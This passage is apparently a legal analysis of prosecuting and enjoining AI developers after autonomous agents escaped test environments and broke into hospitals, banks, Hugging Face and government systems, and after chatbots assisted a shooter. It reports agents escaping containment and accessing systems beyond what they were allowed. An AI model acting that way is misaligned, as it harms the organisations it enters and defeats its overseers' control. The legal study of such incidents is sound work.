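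Prosecuting a company is harder when the relevant knowledge is scattered among its employees. Suppose one engineer knows that agents can get around a network filter, and another knows that a hacking test will run tonight behind that filter. Neither knows enough to see the danger. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what a bank's employees knew, but other judges have been wary of this approach. Combining employees' knowledge also doesn't establish intent if none of them had it.

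A company can't protect itself by refusing to investigate. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was very likely true and took active steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that switched off logging because it expected the logs to show break-ins could be treated as knowing about them. A careless search might be negligent, but it wouldn't count as deliberate ignorance.

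English law traditionally required someone much more senior to be at fault. Only people who represented the company's "directing mind and will", such as its directors, could normally give it a guilty mind. In a 1972 case about a supermarket's misleading price for washing powder, the House of Lords held that a shop manager's failings were not those of Tesco itself. This rule favours large companies, whose directors are often not involved in day-to-day work. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed it for a list of financial crimes, making a company guilty if a senior manager commits one within the scope of their authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained a provision to extend the senior-manager rule to crimes generally.

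Australia's Criminal Code is broader. It treats a company as having the intention, knowledge or recklessness that an offence requires if the company "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager. They can also prove it by showing that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice in the company or in the part of it where the relevant activity took place.

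Suppose a research team at an AI developer routinely noted that an AI agent had escaped, restarted the test and told nobody. A prosecutor could present this routine as a practice that tolerated unauthorised access, without finding a director who had approved it. But the Code also requires a physical act by an employee, officer or agent of the company. "Agent" here has its legal meaning of a person or firm that acts for another, so a prosecutor would probably start from what the engineers did when they launched the test. Prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions, and a court might well hesitate to apply them this broadly.

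### A hospital before and after a police warning

In an invented case, a developer asks an agent to research hospital waiting times. The agent finds a weakness in one hospital's scheduling system, gets in, copies some records and overwrites others. Staff have to cancel a day's operations as a result. Nobody at the company knew that the agent could do this, and nothing in its earlier tests had suggested it.

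The company has probably not committed any of the hacking offences, because nobody there intended the access, knew of it or saw the risk. If the police threatened to prosecute over this first break-in, the company's lawyers could reasonably expect to win.

The police then write to the chief executive. They identify the agent, give the times and network addresses, say that the hospital never consented, and warn that the company may face prosecution if it keeps running the agent as before. The company changes nothing. A week later the agent enters the hospital's system again, and this time a patient comes to harm because staff cannot see her records.

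The warning can't make the first break-in a crime after the fact, because a defendant needs the guilty state of mind at the time of the act. But the company now knows that the agent can break into hospitals, that this hospital does not permit it, and that patients could suffer. If it keeps the agent running without a good reason, it is taking a risk it knows about, which is recklessness. The police have no power to order a shutdown, but after the warning the company can no longer claim it didn't know the risk, and this gives the threat "shut down or face prosecution" most of its legal force.

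Under English law, people can be guilty of a crime if they create a danger by accident and then fail to act on it. In 1980 James Miller fell asleep with a lit cigarette in a house where he was squatting. He woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room without calling for help. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson in 1983 because he had a duty to do something about the fire once he realised he had started it. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a company that learns its agent is inside a hospital's computers and leaves it there.

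Proving recklessness helps a prosecutor only if there is an offence for which recklessness is enough. The table roughly shows how several offences would apply to the hospital case, assuming each country's courts have jurisdiction. No court has tested any of these offences in this way in a case involving an autonomous agent.

| Offence | Fault required | First break-in | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
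| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentional access, knowing the facts that make it unauthorised | Very unlikely | Still difficult, since intention is missing |
| CFAA, reckless damage | Intentional access, then recklessness about damage | Very unlikely | Still difficult, for the same reason |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intention to gain access, knowing it is unauthorised | Very unlikely | Difficult |
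| UK Computer Misuse Act, sections 3 and 3ZA | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, recklessness about the harm | Unlikely | Arguable |
| Australian Criminal Code, access to restricted data | Intentional access, knowing it is unauthorised | Very unlikely | Difficult |
| Australian Criminal Code, modification of data | Knowledge that the change is unauthorised, recklessness about impairment | Unlikely | Arguable |
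| Reckless endangerment, in many US states | Recklessness about death or serious injury | Unlikely | Plausible |
| UK corporate manslaughter, if a patient dies | Gross breach of a duty of care, with senior management playing a substantial part | Difficult | Plausible |
| British health and safety law | None, but the company can show it took all reasonably practicable steps | Arguable | Stronger |

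A warning may therefore help prosecutors least under the federal hacking law, which is the one commentators mention first. Reckless endangerment is a better fit because it doesn't require proof that the company meant to access anything. Even for the British and Australian offences in the middle of the table, a defence lawyer would object that the company could not "know" an act was unauthorised when it only knew the act might happen. The prosecutor would answer that the hospital's refusal was never in doubt.

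Negligence offences depend less on a warning. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, jurors consider whether the company fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it, and whether the way senior management organised its activities was a substantial part of the failure. Before July 2026, a developer could argue that nobody would have expected a research agent to hack a hospital. That argument is much weaker after the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, even for developers whose own agents have never escaped. After a conviction, the court can order the company to fix what led to the death, so this is one of the few criminal charges that leads fairly directly to control of the system.

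Under strict liability, the prosecutor would not have to prove what the company knew. The closest existing example in Britain may be the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect the public from risks their business creates, so far as is reasonably practicable. The company has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It is unclear whether a court would apply this duty to an agent running on servers abroad. A legislature could write a clearer offence, such as operating an agent that enters someone else's computer without permission. The police would then not need to send a warning letter first, but companies that had taken care would also be guilty unless the law gave them a defence.

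To be effective, a warning has to be specific enough that the developer knows what to look for, which attached logs can help with. A general claim that its AI is dangerous is almost no use. It also matters who reads the warning, especially in England, where prosecutors may have to show that a director or senior manager knew about the problem. The company can respond without shutting the agent down for good. If it cuts the agent off from the internet and has outsiders test the repair, running the agent again may be a reasonable risk, even if something later goes wrong.

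OpenAI has already received something like this warning. In an August letter, Alabama and 14 other states told it to "cease and desist" from the kind of testing that had led to the Hugging Face attack, according to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The letter would be an obvious exhibit in a trial over a later break-in, such as the New South Wales incident about two months afterwards. OpenAI would presumably reply that it was monitoring its tests in real time by then. In a recklessness case, a jury would have to decide whether that was enough.

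### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

The best-documented criminal investigation of an AI developer in 2026 concerns what a chatbot told a user. In April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that state prosecutors would determine whether OpenAI was criminally responsible for ChatGPT's part in a shooting at Florida State University. The shooting, on 17 April 2025, killed two people and wounded six others (Fortune, 2026). In the hours before it, the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*.

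Uthmeier's theory is that OpenAI may have aided the crime. In Florida, someone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

That is less clear than he made it sound. Florida's standard jury instructions require that the helper consciously intended the crime to happen. A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was crowded would not be guilty of murder unless she knew what he was planning and wanted to help. Prosecutors can't put ChatGPT on trial, so they would need to show that OpenAI or its staff had that intention. The company says that after learning of the shooting, it found an account that seemed to belong to the suspect and gave the information to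 the police. This was helpful, but it reveals little about what anyone knew beforehand.

State prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials, covering March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm others or themselves and on reporting possible crimes to the police. They also asked for the dates of any changes. Those records could show whether employees had recognised the danger and what they decided to do. Prosecutors also requested a list of employees who worked on ChatGPT and organisation charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. They could use these to identify the people whose knowledge might count as the company's.

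OpenAI may also have a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Courts have applied it to state criminal laws as well as civil claims. But ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model, so it is harder to argue that they are someone else's content.

Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI in June, and Attorney General Uthmeier said in announcing it that the criminal investigation of the company was continuing. On 8 September, he said his office was examining how far executives had been involved, what they had intended and how much they had known about the crimes, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He had announced no charges against OpenAI by then, and he used the same appearance to ask for a new law. In April he had said, "There's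 nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct," according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. His request for legislation suggests he was less confident about the existing law on AI.

Arizona has opened a criminal investigation that comes closer to the hospital example. On 18 November its attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she was investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over an "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She would not name the other companies or the banks, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She was looking at whether companies were breaking state law on an ongoing basis. Prosecutors would have a much better case if agents kept entering banks after their developers found out than they would for a single unexpected incident.

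### Letters that ask and letters that warn

Most prosecutors who have approached AI companies about violence have asked for changes. The letters from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, sent on 3 December, were signed by 21 prosecutors, including New York City's five district attorneys and the chief prosecutors of Denver and Seattle, the Associated Press reported. They went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and several other companies. Besides proposing the human review and crisis protocol, the prosecutors asked that chatbots refuse to help with untraceable guns or avoiding background checks, and that companies publish and audit their firearm policies. They offered to work with the companies and announced no charges.

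The letters could still matter in a later case, because they warn companies of particular dangers and so make it harder for them to claim they didn't know. One example was a shooting in British Columbia in February, in which an 18-year-old woman killed eight people. OpenAI had closed her account months earlier for breaking its rules, but it did not call the police because a human reviewer found no "credible and imminent planning". It later discovered that she had opened a second account.

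This record is more troubling than the public evidence in Florida because someone at OpenAI had considered the risk. But it doesn't establish a crime, since a reviewer who honestly misjudges a threat has not intended the violence that follows, and citizens generally have no duty to report what a stranger might do. OpenAI says that under its new rules it would have referred the account to the police. If it saw similar signs again and ignored them, a prosecutor could cite both the earlier case and the new rules.

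An earlier letter came closer to a threat. In December 2025, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and 41 others wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that encouraged suicide, violence or drug use. According to the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies*, they said developers might be accountable under state criminal laws, some of which make it an offence to encourage someone to commit a crime. They did not accuse any company of breaking these laws. The letter gave the companies general notice of the danger, but a warning about a particular system and a particular victim would be much more useful to a prosecutor.

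### Should executives face prosecution?

Les Leopold, writing for Common Dreams, argues that fear of prison would lead executives to install better safeguards "almost overnight". Executives decide how fast to develop a model and how much to spend on containing it, and they profit when the gamble succeeds. A rich company may treat a fine as a business expense, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. Leopold also points out that a company can now have a machine do something that would be a crime if an employee did it. California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but only in civil cases.

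Uthmeier's September proposal would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. This includes companies with "practical control" over the product's design, training or safety settings. Penalties could include fines, a court-ordered monitor and suspension from operating in Florida.

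The proposal does not specify what a company would have to know to be guilty, which is the hardest part to settle. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) noted that Uthmeier's office had not released the full text. If the final law required no knowledge or carelessness, a firm that merely distributed a model could be guilty because a stranger used it to plan a robbery. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, is narrower, so a company can tell in advance what it must not do. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that the bill would impose criminal penalties on companies that make sexually explicit chatbots available to minors.

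The usual objection to prosecuting executives is that it is unfair. Criminal punishment carries a moral judgement, and it seems wrong to imprison someone for an event they did not choose and could not have predicted. Prosecutors may also find it easier to charge the nearest employee than the people who designed the system. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the test driver but not the company.

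But foreseeability doesn't require anyone to predict the exact method an agent will use. By late 2026, executives knew that agents sometimes left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, even if nobody could say which system would be next or why. Being unable to explain the behaviour is therefore a weaker defence after repeated incidents than after the first. It may also count against a company that puts an agent back online before finding out what went wrong.

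American prosecutors have a precedent for holding executives responsible without proving that they took part in an offence. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, who had been fined $250 because rodents had got into food at a company warehouse. The Food and Drug Administration had written to him about the problem, and inspectors still found rodents when they returned. The court held that an executive could be guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, though he could argue that he had been powerless to prevent it.

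This approach could suit AI developers because it bases liability on having the power to stop the system rather than on wanting the harm. But the Park case depended on a food and drug law that protected the public from dangerous products and required no guilty mind. Courts can't simply apply it to the CFAA, which requires intent, so a legislature would have to create a similar duty for AI. Even then, a long prison sentence would be hard to justify, because courts have been more comfortable with this kind of liability when the punishment is light, as with Park's small fine.

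A stronger objection is that the threat of prosecution could encourage concealment. Authorities learned about many of the 2026 incidents because the developers searched their own records and reported what they found. If each report could send an executive to prison, lawyers might advise a company to search less and write less down. Employees could also refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, a right that American companies do not have, so investigators trying to find out why an agent misbehaved could lose their best witnesses.

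Leniency has not produced much candour either. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it, even though nobody had charged an AI executive with anything at the time. A law that punished silence more severely than the accident would be more promising. It could require a quick report, treat prompt and honest reporting as a reason not to prosecute, and make it a crime to lie about or hide an incident. American prosecutors already have tools of this kind, and used one against the driverless-car company Cruise over a false report to a regulator. The law would still need to deal with companies that report every incident on time but don't fix the problems.

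### When an official threat breaks the law

In the United States, officials can break the law by threatening a company. The main limit on such threats is the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Officials may not suppress speech by threatening the businesses that carry it if they could not lawfully ban that speech directly.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had unconstitutionally censored books without the safeguards of a trial. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police then visited to ask what the distributors had done, and a distributor stopped selling the listed titles.

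*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) involved a more direct demand. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of Backpage, a classified-advertising site. He wrote to Visa and Mastercard, told them to stop processing payments for the site's advertisements, and hinted at legal trouble if they continued. Both companies complied within days. A federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop making such threats. The court said he could criticise Backpage but could not use the power of his office to shut down a channel for speech.

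In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said a New York financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its support for gun rights. She had allegedly offered to be lenient about one insurer's unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would see a threat, given what the official said, the official's power over the company and any consequences the official mentioned. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, so even a company with a good complaint may not be compensated.

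None of these cases would prevent the police from warning a developer about the agent in the hospital. Breaking into a computer is not protected speech, and the officers would be trying to stop a possible crime. In *Bantam Books* the court expressly left room for officials to consult a distributor privately before bringing a case, if they are genuinely trying to help it comply with the law and avoid prosecution. The same warning would be much more suspect if the police sent it because a chatbot had criticised them, or if they threatened the developer's bank to silence the chatbot.

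The law is less settled for chatbots that discuss weapons or suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to decide, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that a Character.AI chatbot's words were protected speech. The suit was brought by the family of a 14-year-old who killed himself after talking to the chatbot. Another court might disagree, and users may have their own right to receive lawful information, which includes some facts about guns. The December letters from Prosecutors Against Gun Violence look like lawful persuasion, because the prosecutors who signed them asked for meetings and threatened nothing, although they have the power to bring charges. If one of them then threatened to charge a company unless it removed legal information, the company could ask a federal court to intervene.

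## Can a court order an AI company to stop?

An injunction binds the company that receives it, unlike a police warning. A judge can grant one long before a trial, and the plaintiff does not have to prove a crime. By early December 2026, state attorneys general and nonprofit groups had asked American courts for injunctions against AI developers, but no public report showed a judge ordering a developer to stop building new models.

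### How a temporary injunction works

A lawsuit can take years. In the meantime a judge can grant a temporary injunction, also called a preliminary injunction, which controls what the parties do until the case ends. Because the judge has not yet heard all the evidence, there is a risk of stopping a lawful business or of letting unlawful harm continue. American courts manage this risk with versions of the same test:

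1. The plaintiff must be likely to win the lawsuit.
2. Without the order, the plaintiff must be likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later.
3. The harm that the order would prevent must outweigh the harm it would do to the defendant, and the order must serve the public interest.

California's courts combine these into two questions: how likely the party seeking the order is to win, and whether refusing the order would do more harm than granting it. A very strong answer to one can make up for a weaker answer to the other.

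Judges enforce injunctions through contempt of court. In civil contempt, the judge tries to make the defendant obey, for example by fining a company for every day it refuses. Criminal contempt punishes deliberate disobedience that has already happened. An injunction normally binds officers and employees who know about it, so an executive who told engineers to ignore a ban on training could go to jail. As with an administrative order, the company usually has to obey first and argue afterwards. Martin Luther King and other ministers marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite an injunction, and in 1967 the Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions without deciding whether the injunction was valid.

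The fines for disobeying a court order can be small. A California state court can impose up to $1,000 for each act of contempt, and the state can seek up to $6,000 for each day that a company intentionally violates an unfair-competition injunction. OpenAI was spending more than 80 times that daily amount to search its own records. A large developer would probably worry more about jail for its executives, who can face up to five days for each act of contempt.

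The wording of an order also affects how easily it can be enforced. Judges are reluctant to punish someone for disobeying an order that a reasonable person could read in two ways. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to take new action, but usually not one that forbids an action. If a judge banned hacking tests and ordered OpenAI to hire outside inspectors, the ban could stay in force during an appeal, but OpenAI could wait to hire the inspectors until the appeal was decided.

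### What Florida asked for

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and it also sued Sam Altman personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June in Highlands County, alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children. The state accuses OpenAI of deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, selling a defective product and creating a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. It is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade-practices law.

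On 2 July, OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the count about children's data depended on federal privacy law. Florida called the move "preposterous" and accused the company of stalling. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A defendant can therefore delay a decision on whether its product is dangerous by more than two months.

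On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state's motion cites new evidence: the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare breach, the attempted hacks of American government websites and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software code.

The table below lists the six things Florida wants the court to forbid, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). It matches each with the legal claim that seems to fit it best.

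| What OpenAI would have to stop doing | Claim that fits best | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval | Negligence or public nuisance | OpenAI mostly develops models outside Florida, and no official body approves them |
| Offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida | Unfair practices or defective product | Minors have some right to receive information |
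| Collecting data from children under 13 without written notice | Unfair practices | Federal privacy law covers the same ground |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn about them | Deceptive practices | The state must show which statements mislead people |
| Misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes | Deceptive practices | Many users know that they are talking to software |
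| Letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged | Unfair practices | A useful follow-up question also prolongs a conversation |

### Would Florida's motion pass the test?

Florida probably has its best chance on the deception claims. It can show the judge OpenAI's advertisements, including messages assuring parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, and compare them with what the product did. But if the advertising misleads parents, the natural remedy is to make OpenAI change it. No customer has been misled by an unreleased model, so deception is a poor reason to stop OpenAI from developing one.

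To stop development, Florida would need to rely mainly on negligence or public nuisance. But it filed its complaint almost six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint concerns ChatGPT's users and asks the court to stop harmful practices "in the State of Florida". Courts generally grant a temporary order only if the plaintiff could win the same kind of order at trial. Florida might therefore have to amend its complaint before it could use the agents' break-ins to justify a ban on new models.

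OpenAI has also contested the product-liability theory in private lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that on 25 November the company was still asking a federal court to dismiss those claims. If OpenAI wins, part of Florida's case will look weaker.

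Florida argues that it does not have to show irreparable harm, only that it is likely to succeed (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). Florida's appeal courts have often presumed irreparable harm when the government enforces a law that protects the public. That presumption should help the state with its trade-practices claim. It less clearly applies to negligence, which any injured person can allege.

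If the judge did ask for proof, Florida could say that no payment makes stolen medical data private again. The state would have more trouble showing that an OpenAI agent was likely to harm Floridians before a trial. OpenAI could argue that there was no emergency, because it had paused training of its most capable models three days before the motion. Florida could reply that the company was free to restart at any time. Courts are rightly wary of refusing an injunction just because the defendant has recently stopped the conduct at issue.

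Florida's lawyers used OpenAI's own words in their argument on the balance of interests. Altman and other industry leaders had said that AI was advancing so fast that countries needed to work together on safety. The state's lawyers wrote that the company's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and Uthmeier invited Altman to support the motion. These statements make it awkward for OpenAI to claim that a slower pace would ruin it. But a company can want rules for its whole industry without agreeing to stop alone. If only OpenAI stopped, its competitors would keep building similar models and the public might be little safer.

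OpenAI made a similar point in its public reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted to work with states on policies that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company", according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. This was a press statement rather than a legal defence, and no court filing by OpenAI opposing the motion was publicly known by late November.

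Florida wants OpenAI to halt development until it has "independent third-party guardrails and approval", but no American body licenses AI models. Unless the judge named an evaluator and a standard, OpenAI would not know how to get permission to resume. A narrower order would have a better chance. The judge could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on computers with any route to the internet until outside experts had inspected the containment. This would address how the Hugging Face attack happened and leave most of OpenAI's work alone.

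Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited by Hindustan Times, and no ruling was public by early December. Two months is a long time to wait for an emergency order, because developers update these systems every few weeks.

### California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Under the "unlawful" ground, a plaintiff can sue over a violation of almost any other law, even if that law itself gives the plaintiff no right to sue. A practice can also be illegal because it is "unfair", even if no other law forbids it. California's courts disagree about how to decide whether a practice is unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it violates a public policy found in a specific law.

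On 29 September, the day after Florida filed its motion, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI on the "unlawful" ground. LASST says the Hugging Face attack violated California's anti-hacking law, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without authorisation. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

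This request is modest because it would forbid only what is already illegal. Its main value would be that another break-in could put OpenAI in contempt of court. But the anti-hacking law applies to people who knowingly access a computer, so LASST faces a problem similar to the one prosecutors face under the federal hacking law. LASST has a lower standard of proof to meet because this is a civil case. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also alleges that OpenAI turned off software that blocks harmful hacking and then failed to supervise the agents carefully.

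Hugging Face would have been a much more natural plaintiff. The anti-hacking law lets a computer's owner sue for losses and ask for an injunction, and Hugging Face has its own records of the attack. But the company indicated it would not take legal action, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he then decided it was important that "somebody do it".

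Hugging Face's decision matters because private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have "lost money or property" because of the practice they are challenging. Voters added this requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64. Before then, anyone could sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers abused this by suing small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. The attorney general and other public prosecutors still do not have to show a loss.

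LASST says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. It claims to have lost the staff time and other resources it spent dealing with the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. An organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its existing mission, but not the cost of preparing the lawsuit. LASST is a group of legal advocates, so OpenAI will presumably argue that LASST's response consisted mostly of preparing to sue.

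### The request to freeze five developers

On 12 November, four other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under the same law. They asked the court to bar each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. People could still use today's ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The groups want the halt to last until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

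The plaintiffs rely on the "unfair" ground and name three California policies that the companies have allegedly violated: promoting the safe development of advanced AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorised access. Tying the claim to policies in existing law improves their chances with judges who use the stricter test. Like LASST, they say they lost resources by diverting them from other work.

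Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies they are suing. They quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could destroy civilisation, and Anthropic's statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Suing five developers at once also avoids the objection that OpenAI would have to stop while its rivals carried on.

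The executives' warnings show that they take the risk seriously, but a judge deciding on an injunction needs to know whether the next model is likely to cause serious harm before the case goes to trial. The nonprofits can answer that even a small chance of a catastrophe is worth preventing. This is a good argument for legislation, but it is harder to use in court because the judge would need an estimate of the risk, and experts disagree widely about it.

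A court balancing the interests at stake would also weigh the expense of a freeze. Venture capitalists invested $366 billion in California's AI industry in 2026, and that money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The phrase "more capable" would also be hard to apply, because a new model might be better at diagnosing diseases and worse at hacking. If the court made an exception for repairs, someone would have to decide what counts as a repair, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably often makes it more capable too.

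### California's suit and public nuisance

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His suit avoids the question of who has lost money. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab".

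OpenAI's reply is a weak legal defence, because a company does not escape liability by showing that others did the same thing. But it could still affect what the judge orders, since a containment rule that other developers could also meet would look fairer than one written to hold OpenAI back.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer as a violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty.

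The lawsuit also gives Bonta more leverage to get evidence. His office complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" along with blog posts and redacted messages, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. If OpenAI now withholds evidence it should hand over, the judge can penalise it in the case itself.

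A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as safety or the use of a road. In California, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. A court that finds a nuisance can order abatement, requiring the defendant to remove the problem or pay others to do so. In New Mexico's case, the court ordered Meta to pay $567 million for abatement on top of the jury's penalty.

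Not all courts accept such a broad use of nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling lawful products. California's claim against OpenAI is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they attacked Hugging Face, whereas Johnson & Johnson did not control how doctors and patients used its drugs.

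OpenAI can argue that each break-in affected a particular organisation rather than a community. Bonta answers that the testing endangers many organisations at once, because nobody knows where an agent will go next. He also argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. That seems right about a hacking test with poor containment, but it would not make all development of advanced models a nuisance.

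### What AB 316 takes away

AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, has been in force since January 2026. It applies when someone claims that an AI system harmed them and sues a company that developed, modified or used it. The four nonprofits cite the law in their complaint.

The law still allows other defences, so OpenAI can argue that its agents did not cause a particular loss, that it could not have foreseen what they would do, or that the victim's poor security was partly to blame. The second argument helps explain why California's complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in an environment with exploitable flaws.

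AB 316 does not make a developer automatically liable, so LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly accessed a computer. OpenAI has described the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed". It could offer this as evidence that nobody at the company had the necessary knowledge, and LASST could object that this is a version of the excuse that AB 316 forbids. LASST has the stronger argument if OpenAI means that the agents' independence relieves it of responsibility, but OpenAI does if it is only saying what its engineers knew.

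AB 316 also may not apply to these suits. It covers harm "to the plaintiff", and neither LASST nor the four nonprofits say that an AI agent broke into their computers. They would have to persuade the judge that diverting staff is the sort of harm the legislature meant.

### Free speech

An injunction can violate the First Amendment if it stops lawful speech before anyone hears it. In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that Minnesota could not use a nuisance law to shut down a newspaper. But in 1986 it held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing a bookshop where prostitution took place. The state was acting against the prostitution, and the owner could sell the same books elsewhere.

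An order to keep hacking agents off the internet is much closer to the bookshop case, because it would target break-ins rather than speech. Florida's demands about conversation are riskier. Judges can forbid misleading advertising, but a ban on prolonging conversations, or on offering ChatGPT to minors, would directly restrict what people can hear and discuss. The dispute has already come up in a private lawsuit. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the widow of a man killed at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to avoid her claims.

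It is unclear whether the First Amendment would allow a court to ban AI development. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. OpenAI could argue that training a language model is a step towards producing speech. A state would have a good response if its order aimed to prevent computer break-ins during testing, but a weaker one if the order banned all new models regardless of their purpose.

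### One state's reach

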